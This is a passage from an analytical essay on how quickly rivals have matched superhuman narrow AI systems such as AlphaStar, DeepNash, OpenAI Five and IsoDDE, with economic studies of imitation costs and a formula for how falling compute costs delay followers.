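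Tamarind did not build these programs, and its author writes that he was at first sceptical of the developers' claims, but the company sells access to the programs. It also took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running it alongside the others, so AlphaFold 3 may have had more or fewer tries than the other programs.

Other researchers soon began using the new programs in their own work. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (October 2026) uses OpenDDE, Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 to sort promising antibody designs from poor ones, with up to 50 predictions from each program for every pair. This set-up is fairer than Tamarind's because AlphaFold 3 runs under the same conditions as the other programs. *Calpha* (November 2026) uses OpenDDE for comparison on single proteins from the CASP16 contest.

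*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares a version of Protenix with ESMFold2 on 18 protein complexes from the same contest. Protenix had an average DockQ of 0.49 and ESMFold2 had 0.45, although ESMFold2 did better on antibodies. With only 18 complexes the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the better model on antibodies is better in general. None of these studies could include IsoDDE.

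In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still called IsoDDE proprietary and said it was scaling up the engine and combining it with AI agents that reason about biological systems. OpenDDE's developers were aiming at the February version, and the company may have moved well past it.

### What secrecy changed

Rivals came close to IsoDDE's antibody score in less than five months without its method, but needed 21 months to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies with the help of its published method. AlphaFold 3's followers had to build a new kind of program, whereas OpenDDE's developers started from finished, open copies of AlphaFold 3 and millions of ready-made training structures. They were therefore still benefiting from the method that DeepMind had published in 2024.

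The report on IsoDDE also showed rivals that far better results were possible, and on which tests. Corso called it "a new baseline to match", and Jaderberg hoped it would galvanise other teams. Between April and July, three groups then released programs that clearly beat AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench's antibodies. They may all have been close to this already, since one of them published only two months after Isomorphic did.

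No open program had publicly matched IsoDDE's reported results for small molecules and affinity by November 2026, nine months after the report. Secrecy may have worked better in these areas, or private data may matter more. Fewer groups may also have tried, since OpenDDE's developers chose to concentrate on proteins and antibodies. A rival may also have matched the results without announcing it. Chai Discovery, which gave away Chai-1 in 2024, kept its successor private, and several other companies in the field have also kept their models private.

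The 144 days are a lower bound on the antibody lag. Isomorphic has not said when IsoDDE first reached the results in its report, and its drug designers were already using the system every day when the company announced it. If IsoDDE had reached those results a year earlier, the lag was about 17 months, not much shorter than the 21 months for AlphaFold 3.

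## Which superhuman systems were copied slowly or not at all?

The systems for Go, chess and protein structure prediction are a biased sample. People cite them as examples of fast copying because rivals copied them in public and wrote about how they did it. A system that nobody copied leaves no such record, and outsiders may never hear of one that its owner kept secret from the start. These omissions make copying look faster than it is. Secret copies make it look slower, because they are missing from the record too.

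Averaging only the systems that were copied can greatly understate the lag. Suppose rivals matched three of five systems after one, one and two years, and nobody has matched the other two in eight years. The average lag for the three copied systems is 16 months. The average for all five is unknown, but it will be at least (1 + 1 + 2 + 8 + 8) / 5 = 4 years.

Most of the systems below have few or no known copies. This sample has the opposite bias, toward slow copying, so it can't give a typical lag either, but it helps show what stops rivals from copying.

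| System | First result | What the developer published | First comparable system | Likely obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libratus, two-player poker | January 2017 | Method | DeepStack, at about the same time | Little |
| Pluribus, six-player poker | 2019 | Method and pseudocode | Unclear, since copiers have reason to hide | Withheld code |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | April 2019 | Method | Unclear, since the game has changed | Cost, changing game |
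| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | December 2018 | Method and pseudocode | SCC, December 2020, going by results against humans | Cost, closed ranking system |
| DeepNash, Stratego | April 2022 | Method | Ataraxos, by August 2025, and stronger | Missing technique |
| Medallion, trading | 1988 | Almost nothing | None publicly known | Secrecy |
| Colossus, codebreaking | 1944 | Nothing until the 1970s | None for the same task | Secrecy, end of the war |

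### Poker programs and the reasons to hide a copy

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A team led by researchers at the University of Alberta had just finished testing its own program, DeepStack, against other professionals. The two programs never played each other, so one may have been much stronger, but Libratus spent little time as the only program that had beaten professionals at this game.

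Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* presented Pluribus, which beat top professionals at six-player poker. It needed little computing. Calculating its basic strategy took eight days and cost about $144, according to WordDisk's *Pluribus (poker bot)*.

The developers of Pluribus published pseudocode describing every step in a way other researchers could follow, but they did not release the program itself. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, they feared that releasing it would spread superhuman poker programs and disrupt online poker. *Let's Read* quotes a disclosure from the Pluribus paper that two companies, both part-owned by Brown and Sandholm, held exclusive licences to the older code that made up most of the program.

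A skilled group could probably have rebuilt Pluribus from the pseudocode, given how little the computing cost. But a program that plays online for money is profitable only while the poker site and the other players don't notice it, so anyone who copied Pluribus successfully would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a well-known public copy is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one.

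Commercial solvers such as PioSolver, on sale since 2015, calculate near-optimal play for a two-player situation that the user sets up. This is a narrower task than playing a whole six-player game, and outsiders can't test a solver against Pluribus. Facebook's ReBeL beat a top professional at the two-player game in 2020, but Brown helped develop it too, so it is weak evidence of how fast rivals could catch up.

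### OpenAI Five and a game that kept changing

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing.

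OpenAI Five played only a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its developers removed some items that let a player control several units at once. A rival could have matched it with the same 17 heroes without mastering the full game, which would have been harder.

Training OpenAI Five took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. OpenAI then trained a second program from scratch with the final design, which took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. A rival with the finished design could therefore have managed with a fifth of the computing, but OpenAI did not release the second program's trained weights, so the rival would still have had to do its own training run.

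The game itself was a further obstacle because its owner, Valve, regularly changes the heroes, items and map. OpenAI had to adapt its network more than twenty times during training, to its own changes as well as Valve's, and switched to a new version of the game eight days before OpenAI Five played Team OG. A program that beat today's champions would be playing a different version of the game against different people, so the win wouldn't establish that it was as good as OpenAI Five.

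Tencent avoided this problem by working on a game it owned, Honor of Kings, which resembles Dota 2. In 2020 it reported a program that beat top professionals with a pool of 40 heroes to choose from. This came within about a year and a half of a similar result in Dota 2, but the two programs have no common score because they play different games.

### AlphaStar and its partial copies

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, each with its own units. In December 2018, an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals. It played one race on one map, and could see more of the map at once than a human can.

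The final version of AlphaStar, from 2019, played all three StarCraft II races under restrictions that a professional player had approved. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports anonymous tests on Battle.net, the game's official online service. AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players in Europe, which left well over a hundred people ahead of it. Dario Wünsch, a professional who helped with the project, says in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that it "doesn't feel superhuman". AlphaStar therefore falls just short of superhuman, although people often list it as a superhuman system.

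Its training was expensive because a program in ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without getting better overall, as if it learned to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. DeepMind therefore trained twelve programs together in a "league". Three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat all the others. The other nine were trained to exploit weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so that the main agents had to fix them. All twelve started by imitating human games, and imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of players.

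*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates what it would cost an outsider to repeat this, at $8 an hour for each of the 32 TPU devices per agent:

44 days × 24 hours × 12 agents × 32 devices × $8 ≈ $3.2 million

The estimate leaves out failed experiments, testing and the thousands of ordinary processors that ran the games. DeepMind published pseudocode and a detailed description of the network but did not release the final weights. The human games were already public.

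*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Tencent first tried to copy AlphaStar faithfully with far less hardware. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. The copy failed in repeated runs, with its main agent settling within days on one of two early attacks and no longer finding new strategies.

Han and colleagues then started some of the opponents from copies trained on particular human strategies, so the league had variety from the beginning. They also wrote rules for basic facts about the game, such as which building a player needs before producing a certain unit, because learning these by trial and error took a huge number of games. The resulting program, which played only one race on one map, won 35 of 36 games against four strong players, two of them at Grandmaster level. Han and colleagues could not get an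 official rating without permission from Blizzard, the game's owner, whereas DeepMind had worked with Blizzard.

| Program | Date | Training | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar, DeepMind | October 2019 | 3,072 TPU cores for 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players with all three races |
| TStarBot-X, Tencent | November 2020 | 144 GPUs for 57 days | 35–1 against four Master and Grandmaster players |
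| SCC | December 2020 | About a tenth of AlphaStar's computing | Beat top professionals in a live event |
| DI-star, SenseTime | June 2022 | Five weeks, 100 million games | Level with top professionals, by the company's account |

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports the strongest early result, 14 months after DeepMind published AlphaStar's method and two years after the first demonstration. SenseTime (2022) released its program as open source, so others can examine it. Beating a few professionals is easier than holding a high rank against thousands of opponents, some of whom use unusual strategies. Rivals had probably come close to AlphaStar by 2022, but it wasn't available for a match, and the results don't show that any of them had equalled it in the full game.

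DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tests how well programs can learn StarCraft II from recorded human games alone. The best of these programs beat an earlier version of AlphaStar that only imitated human play in 90% of games, but DeepMind was not trying to match the final AlphaStar.

Superhuman play in simpler strategy games now takes little compute. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for Generals.io, a small online war game with hidden information, in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Training took 28 GPU-days, compared with about 8,200 for TStarBot-X. The GPUs may differ and StarCraft II is a much harder game, so the ratio doesn't measure how far the compute needed to copy AlphaStar has fallen. The result does suggest that some of the compute-heavy parts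 of league training may be unnecessary, because this program used plain self-play.

### Stratego and a missing technique

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the game. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest Stratego website, and placed third there. It played like a human expert but was not clearly better than the best humans.

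Three years later, a small group of university researchers built the first superhuman program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer could study its play between games over three weeks, but Ataraxos did not adapt to him. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

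DeepMind had spent far more on DeepNash, a weaker program. Sokota and colleagues estimate that their main training run had about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and used 1/30 as many games. Newer hardware and a fast simulator explain part of the saving, but hardware can't explain why they needed fewer games.

Stratego's hidden pieces had made it hard to search ahead. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 hands, few enough for a poker program to consider them all, but Stratego pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepNash relied on what its network had learned, without searching. Ataraxos has an extra network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. Before each move, it samples many plausible arrangements, plays out every candidate move against them, and shifts towards the moves that do best. During the match, this took little more than a second per move.

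Ataraxos also had a better way to avoid cycling through the same strategies in training. At first, a strong penalty kept its play varied while it learned in large steps. The penalty and the steps then shrank together, so it could settle on good play without becoming predictable too soon.

Without these techniques, even a rival with DeepMind's budget might have failed. The program that ended the long gap was cheap, so cost can't explain the delay. Either the techniques were hard to find or few people were looking for them.

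### Medallion and Colossus

Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund firm, has run its Medallion fund since 1988. The fund finds statistical patterns in prices and trades on them by computer. Its returns measure how well it does this one task, though it isn't a clean example of a superhuman narrow system because people keep revising the models.

The Medallion Fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell examined these figures and could not explain them with any known theory of markets. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund’s Success* reports one losing year after fees and says that only employees and a few people connected to the firm can invest. *The Greatest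 Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) claims that returns rose further after the founder, Jim Simons, stepped back in 2010, but figures for a closed fund are hard to check.

No rival is publicly known to have matched this record in 38 years. Employees sign secrecy agreements (PWL Capital, 2020), and a fund's trades reveal much less about its method than a published paper would. A rival that found the same patterns would also keep them secret, because competing trades make them less profitable.

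Renaissance itself has not repeated Medallion's results on a larger scale. In 2016 Medallion gained 25% after fees, while two of the company's bigger funds gained 21.5% and 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Knowing the method may therefore not be enough to earn the same returns on much more money.

Colossus was an electronic machine that the engineer Tommy Flowers built for Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park. From early 1944 it helped them find the settings of the Lorenz cipher machine, which the German high command used for its most important messages. Colossus counted patterns in the intercepted text far faster than people could.

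The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so Britain nominally had it to itself for about thirty years. Britain used it in the war for only about fifteen months, because Germany's surrender ended the messages it was built to read. Secrecy also didn't keep electronic computing exclusive to Britain, since engineers in the United States had built ENIAC, a more flexible electronic computer, by the end of 1945 without copying Colossus. Britain had shared some of its other codebreaking technology during the war, and from 1943 the US Navy built its own version of the British machines for breaking Enigma, another German cipher.

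Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking achieved. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley was important but "not the war winner" many Britons believe it was. He adds in a CNN interview, carried by MyJoyOnline, that intelligence can't win a war without military force.

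Hinsley and Ferris both judge Bletchley as a whole, so neither estimate gives the value of Colossus alone. Both estimates also depend on guesses about how the Allies would have fought without the intelligence. Ferris's point about force doesn't refute Hinsley's estimate, since codebreaking could have shortened the war by years even if the Allies would have won without it.

### Secrecy, cost, closed tests and lack of interest

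Secrecy worked best when outsiders knew neither the method nor the results. Almost nobody knew Colossus existed for decades, so nobody could set out to match it. Medallion's returns did become public, but rivals still had no method to follow. Partial secrecy offers less protection. DeepMind withheld AlphaStar's weights, but other companies' systems were beating professionals within two years of its first demonstration. IsoDDE falls in between so far. Its developer published only its scores, and nobody has publicly matched its results on small molecules.

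Rivals can usually afford to copy a system if they are willing to spend the money. A company of Tencent's size could have paid $3.2 million to repeat AlphaStar's training, but its researchers used only 144 GPUs. For universities, the cost was a barrier, at least until someone found a cheaper method.

Even if a rival can build a copy, a changing or closed test makes it harder to prove that the copy is as good as the original. Valve's updates and Blizzard's control of the rankings had this effect. When Blizzard changed the map selection a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, DeepMind played on the four maps that had stayed in use, but the longer a rival takes, the less of the original test remains. In such cases, "never matched" may only mean that nobody can make the comparison.

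Lack of interest is the hardest obstacle to document, because people rarely publish their reasons for not doing something. The second team to beat a world champion gets much less attention than the first for nearly the same work. Owners also lose interest. IBM retired Deep Blue after one famous match, and OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five within days of its public games. Rivals could then no longer try to beat these systems and had little to gain from copying them.

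The lack of a copy is therefore good evidence that copying is difficult only if capable rivals tried and failed. Tencent failed in its first attempt to copy AlphaStar, though its researchers then found a way around the problem. OpenAI Five may have no direct match because rivals did not seriously try to build one. Medallion is the strongest case for a system staying exclusive, because its returns of 66% a year give every other fund a reason to try to copy it.

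## Why does copying cost less than inventing?

The first developer of a system pays for the designs that fail as well as the one that works, and starts without knowing whether any design will work. A follower can avoid much of this cost, but the savings depend on what the leader reveals and what the follower already knows.

### What a follower saves

The most basic help a rival gets is proof that the goal can be reached. As Wu notes, AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could become superhuman at Go without learning from human games. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. It is worth starting only if success would bring in more than $50 million. Once someone else has succeeded, a rival who is sure of repeating the result needs to bring in only more than $10 million.

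A published method spares followers much of the search for a design that works. If ten designs look equally promising and only one works, an inventor who tries them in random order will test five or six on average, while a follower can start with the one that works. Tencent, for example, built its Go program PhoenixGo on AlphaGo Zero's architecture, according to *Learning to Play*.

The final training run also gets cheaper with time. For example, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

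Data may cost the follower nothing. The rules of Go are free, and OpenFold's developers could use the same public protein structures as DeepMind. A follower can also train on a leader's outputs, and so benefit from computing that someone else has already paid for. Stockfish's developers do this with positions that Leela has scored.

People who change employers take their know-how with them. Noam Brown, for example, worked on Libratus at Carnegie Mellon and later on ReBeL at Facebook. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that more efficient training methods were spreading mainly through such moves, because the leading AI companies had stopped publishing even basic details of their models.

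Volunteers can supply the computing, as they did for Leela Zero (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). This spreads the cost over many unpaid people, though it doesn't reduce the total. An open licence also lets a follower legally build on a finished program, as OpenDDE's developers did with Protenix-v1.

A leader can block some of these routes by keeping its method, outputs and code secret. But once it announces its results, rivals know the task can be done, and the leader can't stop computing from getting cheaper or withdraw data that was always public.

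### Imitation costs in four industries

Economists tried to measure how much copying saves long before these programs existed. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The products came from major firms in the north-eastern United States, which the researchers chose more or less at random, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take.

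On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. At that ratio, a rival would need three and a half years to imitate a product that took five years to develop. The innovator would have the market to itself for that time if the rival began work on launch day, and for longer if the rival started later.

Many products were far from these averages. For about half, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that rivals lacked and its patents did not reveal.

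Patents usually made imitation only slightly more expensive. The firms' median estimate was that a patent raised imitation costs by 11%, with about 30% in drugs and 7% in electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the increase was under 20% for 23 of 33 products but at least 100% for six. For two products that the innovators had kept secret, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by requiring the firm to disclose how the product worked. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

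The saving may be much larger for a game program. The 1981 figures include the cost of building factories and starting production and marketing, which an imitator has to pay even if it knows exactly how the product works. A Go program needs no factory, and KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with a fiftieth of the computing. That fraction isn't directly comparable with the 65%, though, because it leaves out the developers' time and the failed experiments for both programs.

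### Why followers need researchers of their own

Using information can be expensive even when the information itself is free. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about the subject. A firm's research therefore produces new results and also makes the firm better at using other people's.

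This fits several of the groups that copied DeepMind's systems. Facebook had already built a Go program called Darkforest before it built ELF OpenGo. David Baker's group had come second in CASP14 before it built RoseTTAFold.

In Cohen and Levinthal's account, a firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which they call "lockout". It no longer notices which developments matter, and it has more to learn the longer it waits. Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because new staff need time to learn how the firm works and their colleagues have to know enough to use their expertise.

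Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms do research partly to learn from others, using data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. If so, firms should do more research where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science, because basic researchers rarely have a particular firm's needs in mind. Firms did spend a larger share of their sales on research in industries where basic science was more relevant, but the relevance of applied science had no such effect overall.

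Economists had usually expected easy copying to discourage research, since rivals share the benefits. But in chemicals and electrical equipment, Cohen and Levinthal found signs that firms spent more on research where results leaked out more easily. They argue that leaks give a firm more to learn from, and that it needs its own researchers to do the learning.

The evidence is indirect because it covers how much firms spent on research, not how well they copied, so it doesn't prove that a firm needs researchers to copy. Cohen and Levinthal also allow for an extreme case in which using outside knowledge takes no expertise. A program with public weights comes close to this for people who only want to run it, but they would still need expertise to improve it or build their own.

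### How long a smaller budget delays a follower

A simple formula illustrates how falling costs let in followers with less money. Suppose the computing for a fixed ability costs C today, and this cost halves every h months. After t months it is C × 2^(−t/h). A follower with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which happens after

T = h × log₂(C/B)

The logarithm is the number of halvings the follower has to wait for. With a fiftyfold gap, like the one between ELF OpenGo's computing and KataGo's, it is log₂ 50, or about 5.64. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using h = 9 gives

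T = 9 × 5.64 ≈ 51 months

The real wait was much shorter, about 14 months from ELF OpenGo's prototype in April 2018 to KataGo's run in June 2019. The table compares the halving time this implies with two examples from Pilz and colleagues. In the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price.

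| Example | Fall in cost | Time | Implied halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet classifier, 2017 to 2021 | 200-fold, in dollars | 48 months | 6 months |
| Language model at GPT-3's level, 2020 to 2022 | 10-fold, in dollars | 24 months | 7 months |
| Go, ELF OpenGo to KataGo | 50-fold, in GPU time | 14 months | 2½ months |

The dollar figures reflect cheaper hardware as well as better methods. The amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. If the computing required also halves every nine months, the dollar cost would halve about every six and a half months, which is close to the first two rows. ELF OpenGo and KataGo ran on the same type of GPU, so none of the saving in Go came from hardware.

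KataGo cost less to train than the formula predicted, partly because Wu looked for savings himself instead of waiting for others to make training cheaper. AlphaZero's method was general-purpose, which left him many savings to find. A ten-year average for image classifiers is a poor guide to what one skilled programmer can do with a new method in a year.

The formula also covers only the final training run. It assumes the follower knows the method, has the data and wants to build the system. If the leader releases its weights, or a rival steals them, the wait ends at once, whatever C and B are. Followers' budgets can grow too, and costs can't halve forever.

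Computing power is hardly an obstacle to building some narrow systems. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

### When the leader keeps moving

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which helps the leader as well. In their model, performance p depends on the money invested, i, through a function f that improves over time:

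p = f(i, t), with f(i, t + 1) > f(i, t)

The inequality holds for every budget, so the leader gains from the same improvements that let others in.

In the example with the fiftyfold gap, the follower reaches the leader's old level after 51 months. By then, the leader can use its original budget for a training run that would have cost 50 times as much at the start, so the follower is still 51 months behind. The lag grows if the leader also spends more, and Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors have doubled their spending on training every two years. If the follower's budget stays the same, the lag then grows by four and a half months each year, which is half the time it takes for the cost of reaching a given level to halve.

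A follower catches up only if something holds the leader back. The leader may stop, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which leaves followers with a fixed target. AlphaZero's rivals were likewise trying to match results from 2017 and 2018.

A performance ceiling also helps followers, because near it, extra computing barely improves the leader's system. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had almost no room to improve since. The ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device only has to understand a fixed list of commands, its owner gains nothing from a program that also recognises rarer words. AlphaFold 2 came near a ceiling in predicting the structures of many single proteins, so a follower that matched it had little left to improve there.

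Co-folding still had plenty of room for improvement. The first open program known to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies came out in the same month that Isomorphic Labs reported much better scores for IsoDDE. The followers had caught up with the system the leader published in 2024, but not with the one it was using in 2026.

Even a small remaining gap can matter where the reward goes to whoever is better. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, in which a slightly faster program can take a profit before its competitors react. In other markets, a leader may keep its customers after rivals match its technology, because switching would cost those customers too much.

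### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that better methods help everyone equally. Research on language models since 2025 has cast doubt on this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main improvements. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scale.

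Much of the remaining saving in computing seems to appear only in large models. The biggest improvement was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

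A small developer may therefore face a much longer halving time. A 22,000-fold fall over eleven years is a halving every nine months, but a hundredfold fall over the same period is a halving every 20 months. At the slower rate, closing a fiftyfold gap would take more than nine years. These figures are rough, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights and the conclusions about big systems are extrapolations.

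*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may have arisen because developers expected to have more computing every year and so looked for methods that suit large training runs. If their computing stopped growing, they might find more methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. KataGo supports this, since Wu found large savings on a small budget.

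Small developers may also benefit less because of secrecy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which low-budget systems eventually catch up with the best ones because hardware and methods improve for everyone. In this model, catching up takes longer if leading companies keep their improvements secret, but it still happens as long as some progress reaches the whole field.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for both effects in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used statistics to estimate how much computing, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own methods contributed to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability.

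Their results fit Pilz and colleagues' argument. The computing used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and computing accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Meanwhile, the computing needed to reach a fixed low score fell fiftyfold among the major developers in at most 26 months, halving at least every five months on average. Developers with smaller budgets could therefore soon match old abilities, while the newest abilities went to whoever could pay for the most computing.

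Shared and private methods contributed about equally to that fiftyfold fall, so a developer with only the shared methods would have saved much less. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Part of this advantage may come from copying, because Mertens and colleagues count training with a stronger "teacher" model among a developer's own methods.

These are general language models, and the balance between computing and technique may differ for narrow systems. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, developers' own methods mattered somewhat more, though computing still explained 73% of the best model's performance. Technique may therefore matter more on specialised tasks. If so, catching up would depend more on having a good idea and less on the size of the group.

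## How does the speed compare with other technologies?

Rivals have usually matched the superhuman game and protein programs of the past decade within about two years. Competitors took 3.4 years on average to enter the market for major new American products between 1967 and 1986, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. Developers of large language models match one another even faster, sometimes within weeks.

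The table gives a range where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a match or when to start counting. The last column shows what the first developer had made public before a rival matched its work.

| System or technology | Clock starts | First match | Measure | Months | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, chess | Beats Kasparov, May 1997 | Drawn matches from 2002, or Deep Fritz's win in 2006 | Match against the world champion | 66–114 | General method |
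| AlphaGo, Go | Beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | Beating top professionals | 26 at most | Method |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Paper, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 or February 2019 | Beating top professionals, or estimated strength | 7–16 | Method |
| AlphaZero, chess | Preprint, December 2017 | Leela and Stockfish, February to May 2019 | Estimated strength | 14–17 | Method |
| AlphaFold 2 | CASP14 result, November 2020 | OpenFold, by November 2022 | Accuracy on recent structures | 24 at most | Method and weights |
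| AlphaFold 3, antibodies | First results, October 2023, or paper, May 2024 | Protenix-v1, February 2026 | Correct interfaces | 21–28 | Method |
| IsoDDE, antibodies | Report, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 | Correct interfaces | 5, if close is enough | Neither |
| New products around 1900 | Goes on sale | First competitors | Any competing product | Almost 400 on average | Varied |
| New products, 1967–86 | Goes on sale | First competitors | Any competing product | 41 on average | Varied |
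| Atomic bomb | American test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | Test explosion | 49 | Little |
| Hydrogen bomb | American test, November 1952 | Soviet test, August 1953 or November 1955 | Test explosion | 9–37 | Little |
| Satellite | Soviet launch, October 1957 | American launch, January 1958 | Reaching orbit | 4 | Little |
| Stealth aircraft | American service, 1983 | Countermeasures by 2002, or Chinese fighter in 2017 | Countering it, or flying one | About 230–400 | Little |
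| GPT-3 | Paper, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Similar model with released weights | 23 | Method |
| GPT-4 | Release, March 2023 | Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | Programming test, released weights | 16 | Neither |
| GPT-5 | Release, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Broad index, released weights | 5–8 | Neither |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Release, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Broad index | Under 1 | Neither |
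| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Releases, November 2025 and February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber tests, released weights | 4–7 | Neither |

All the game and protein systems in the table except Deep Blue come from DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs, and DeepMind published the methods for all of these except IsoDDE. The lags therefore mostly measure how fast other groups can follow one unusually open company. The table also leaves out narrow systems that nobody is known to have matched, such as the Medallion fund's trading programs.

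### New products in American markets

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (2001), Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of its first competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on early entrants, also concludes that imitation and substitution seem to come faster than they used to.

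In these figures, a competitor only has to sell a rival product, even one worse than the original. By the same standard, the lag for Go programs would be much shorter than seven months, because Leela Zero was already playing, though badly, within weeks of DeepMind's paper. The product lags also look short because they are measured from when the original goes on sale, after its inventor has developed it and prepared to manufacture it. Most of the AI lags are measured from the first public result.

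The sample has the same bias, since products that never attracted a competitor have no entry date. A list of major innovations probably also favours products that grew into large markets, which attract competitors. The fall over the century is harder to explain by bias, unless the bias changed over that time.

Rivals learn about new products before they are released. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked.

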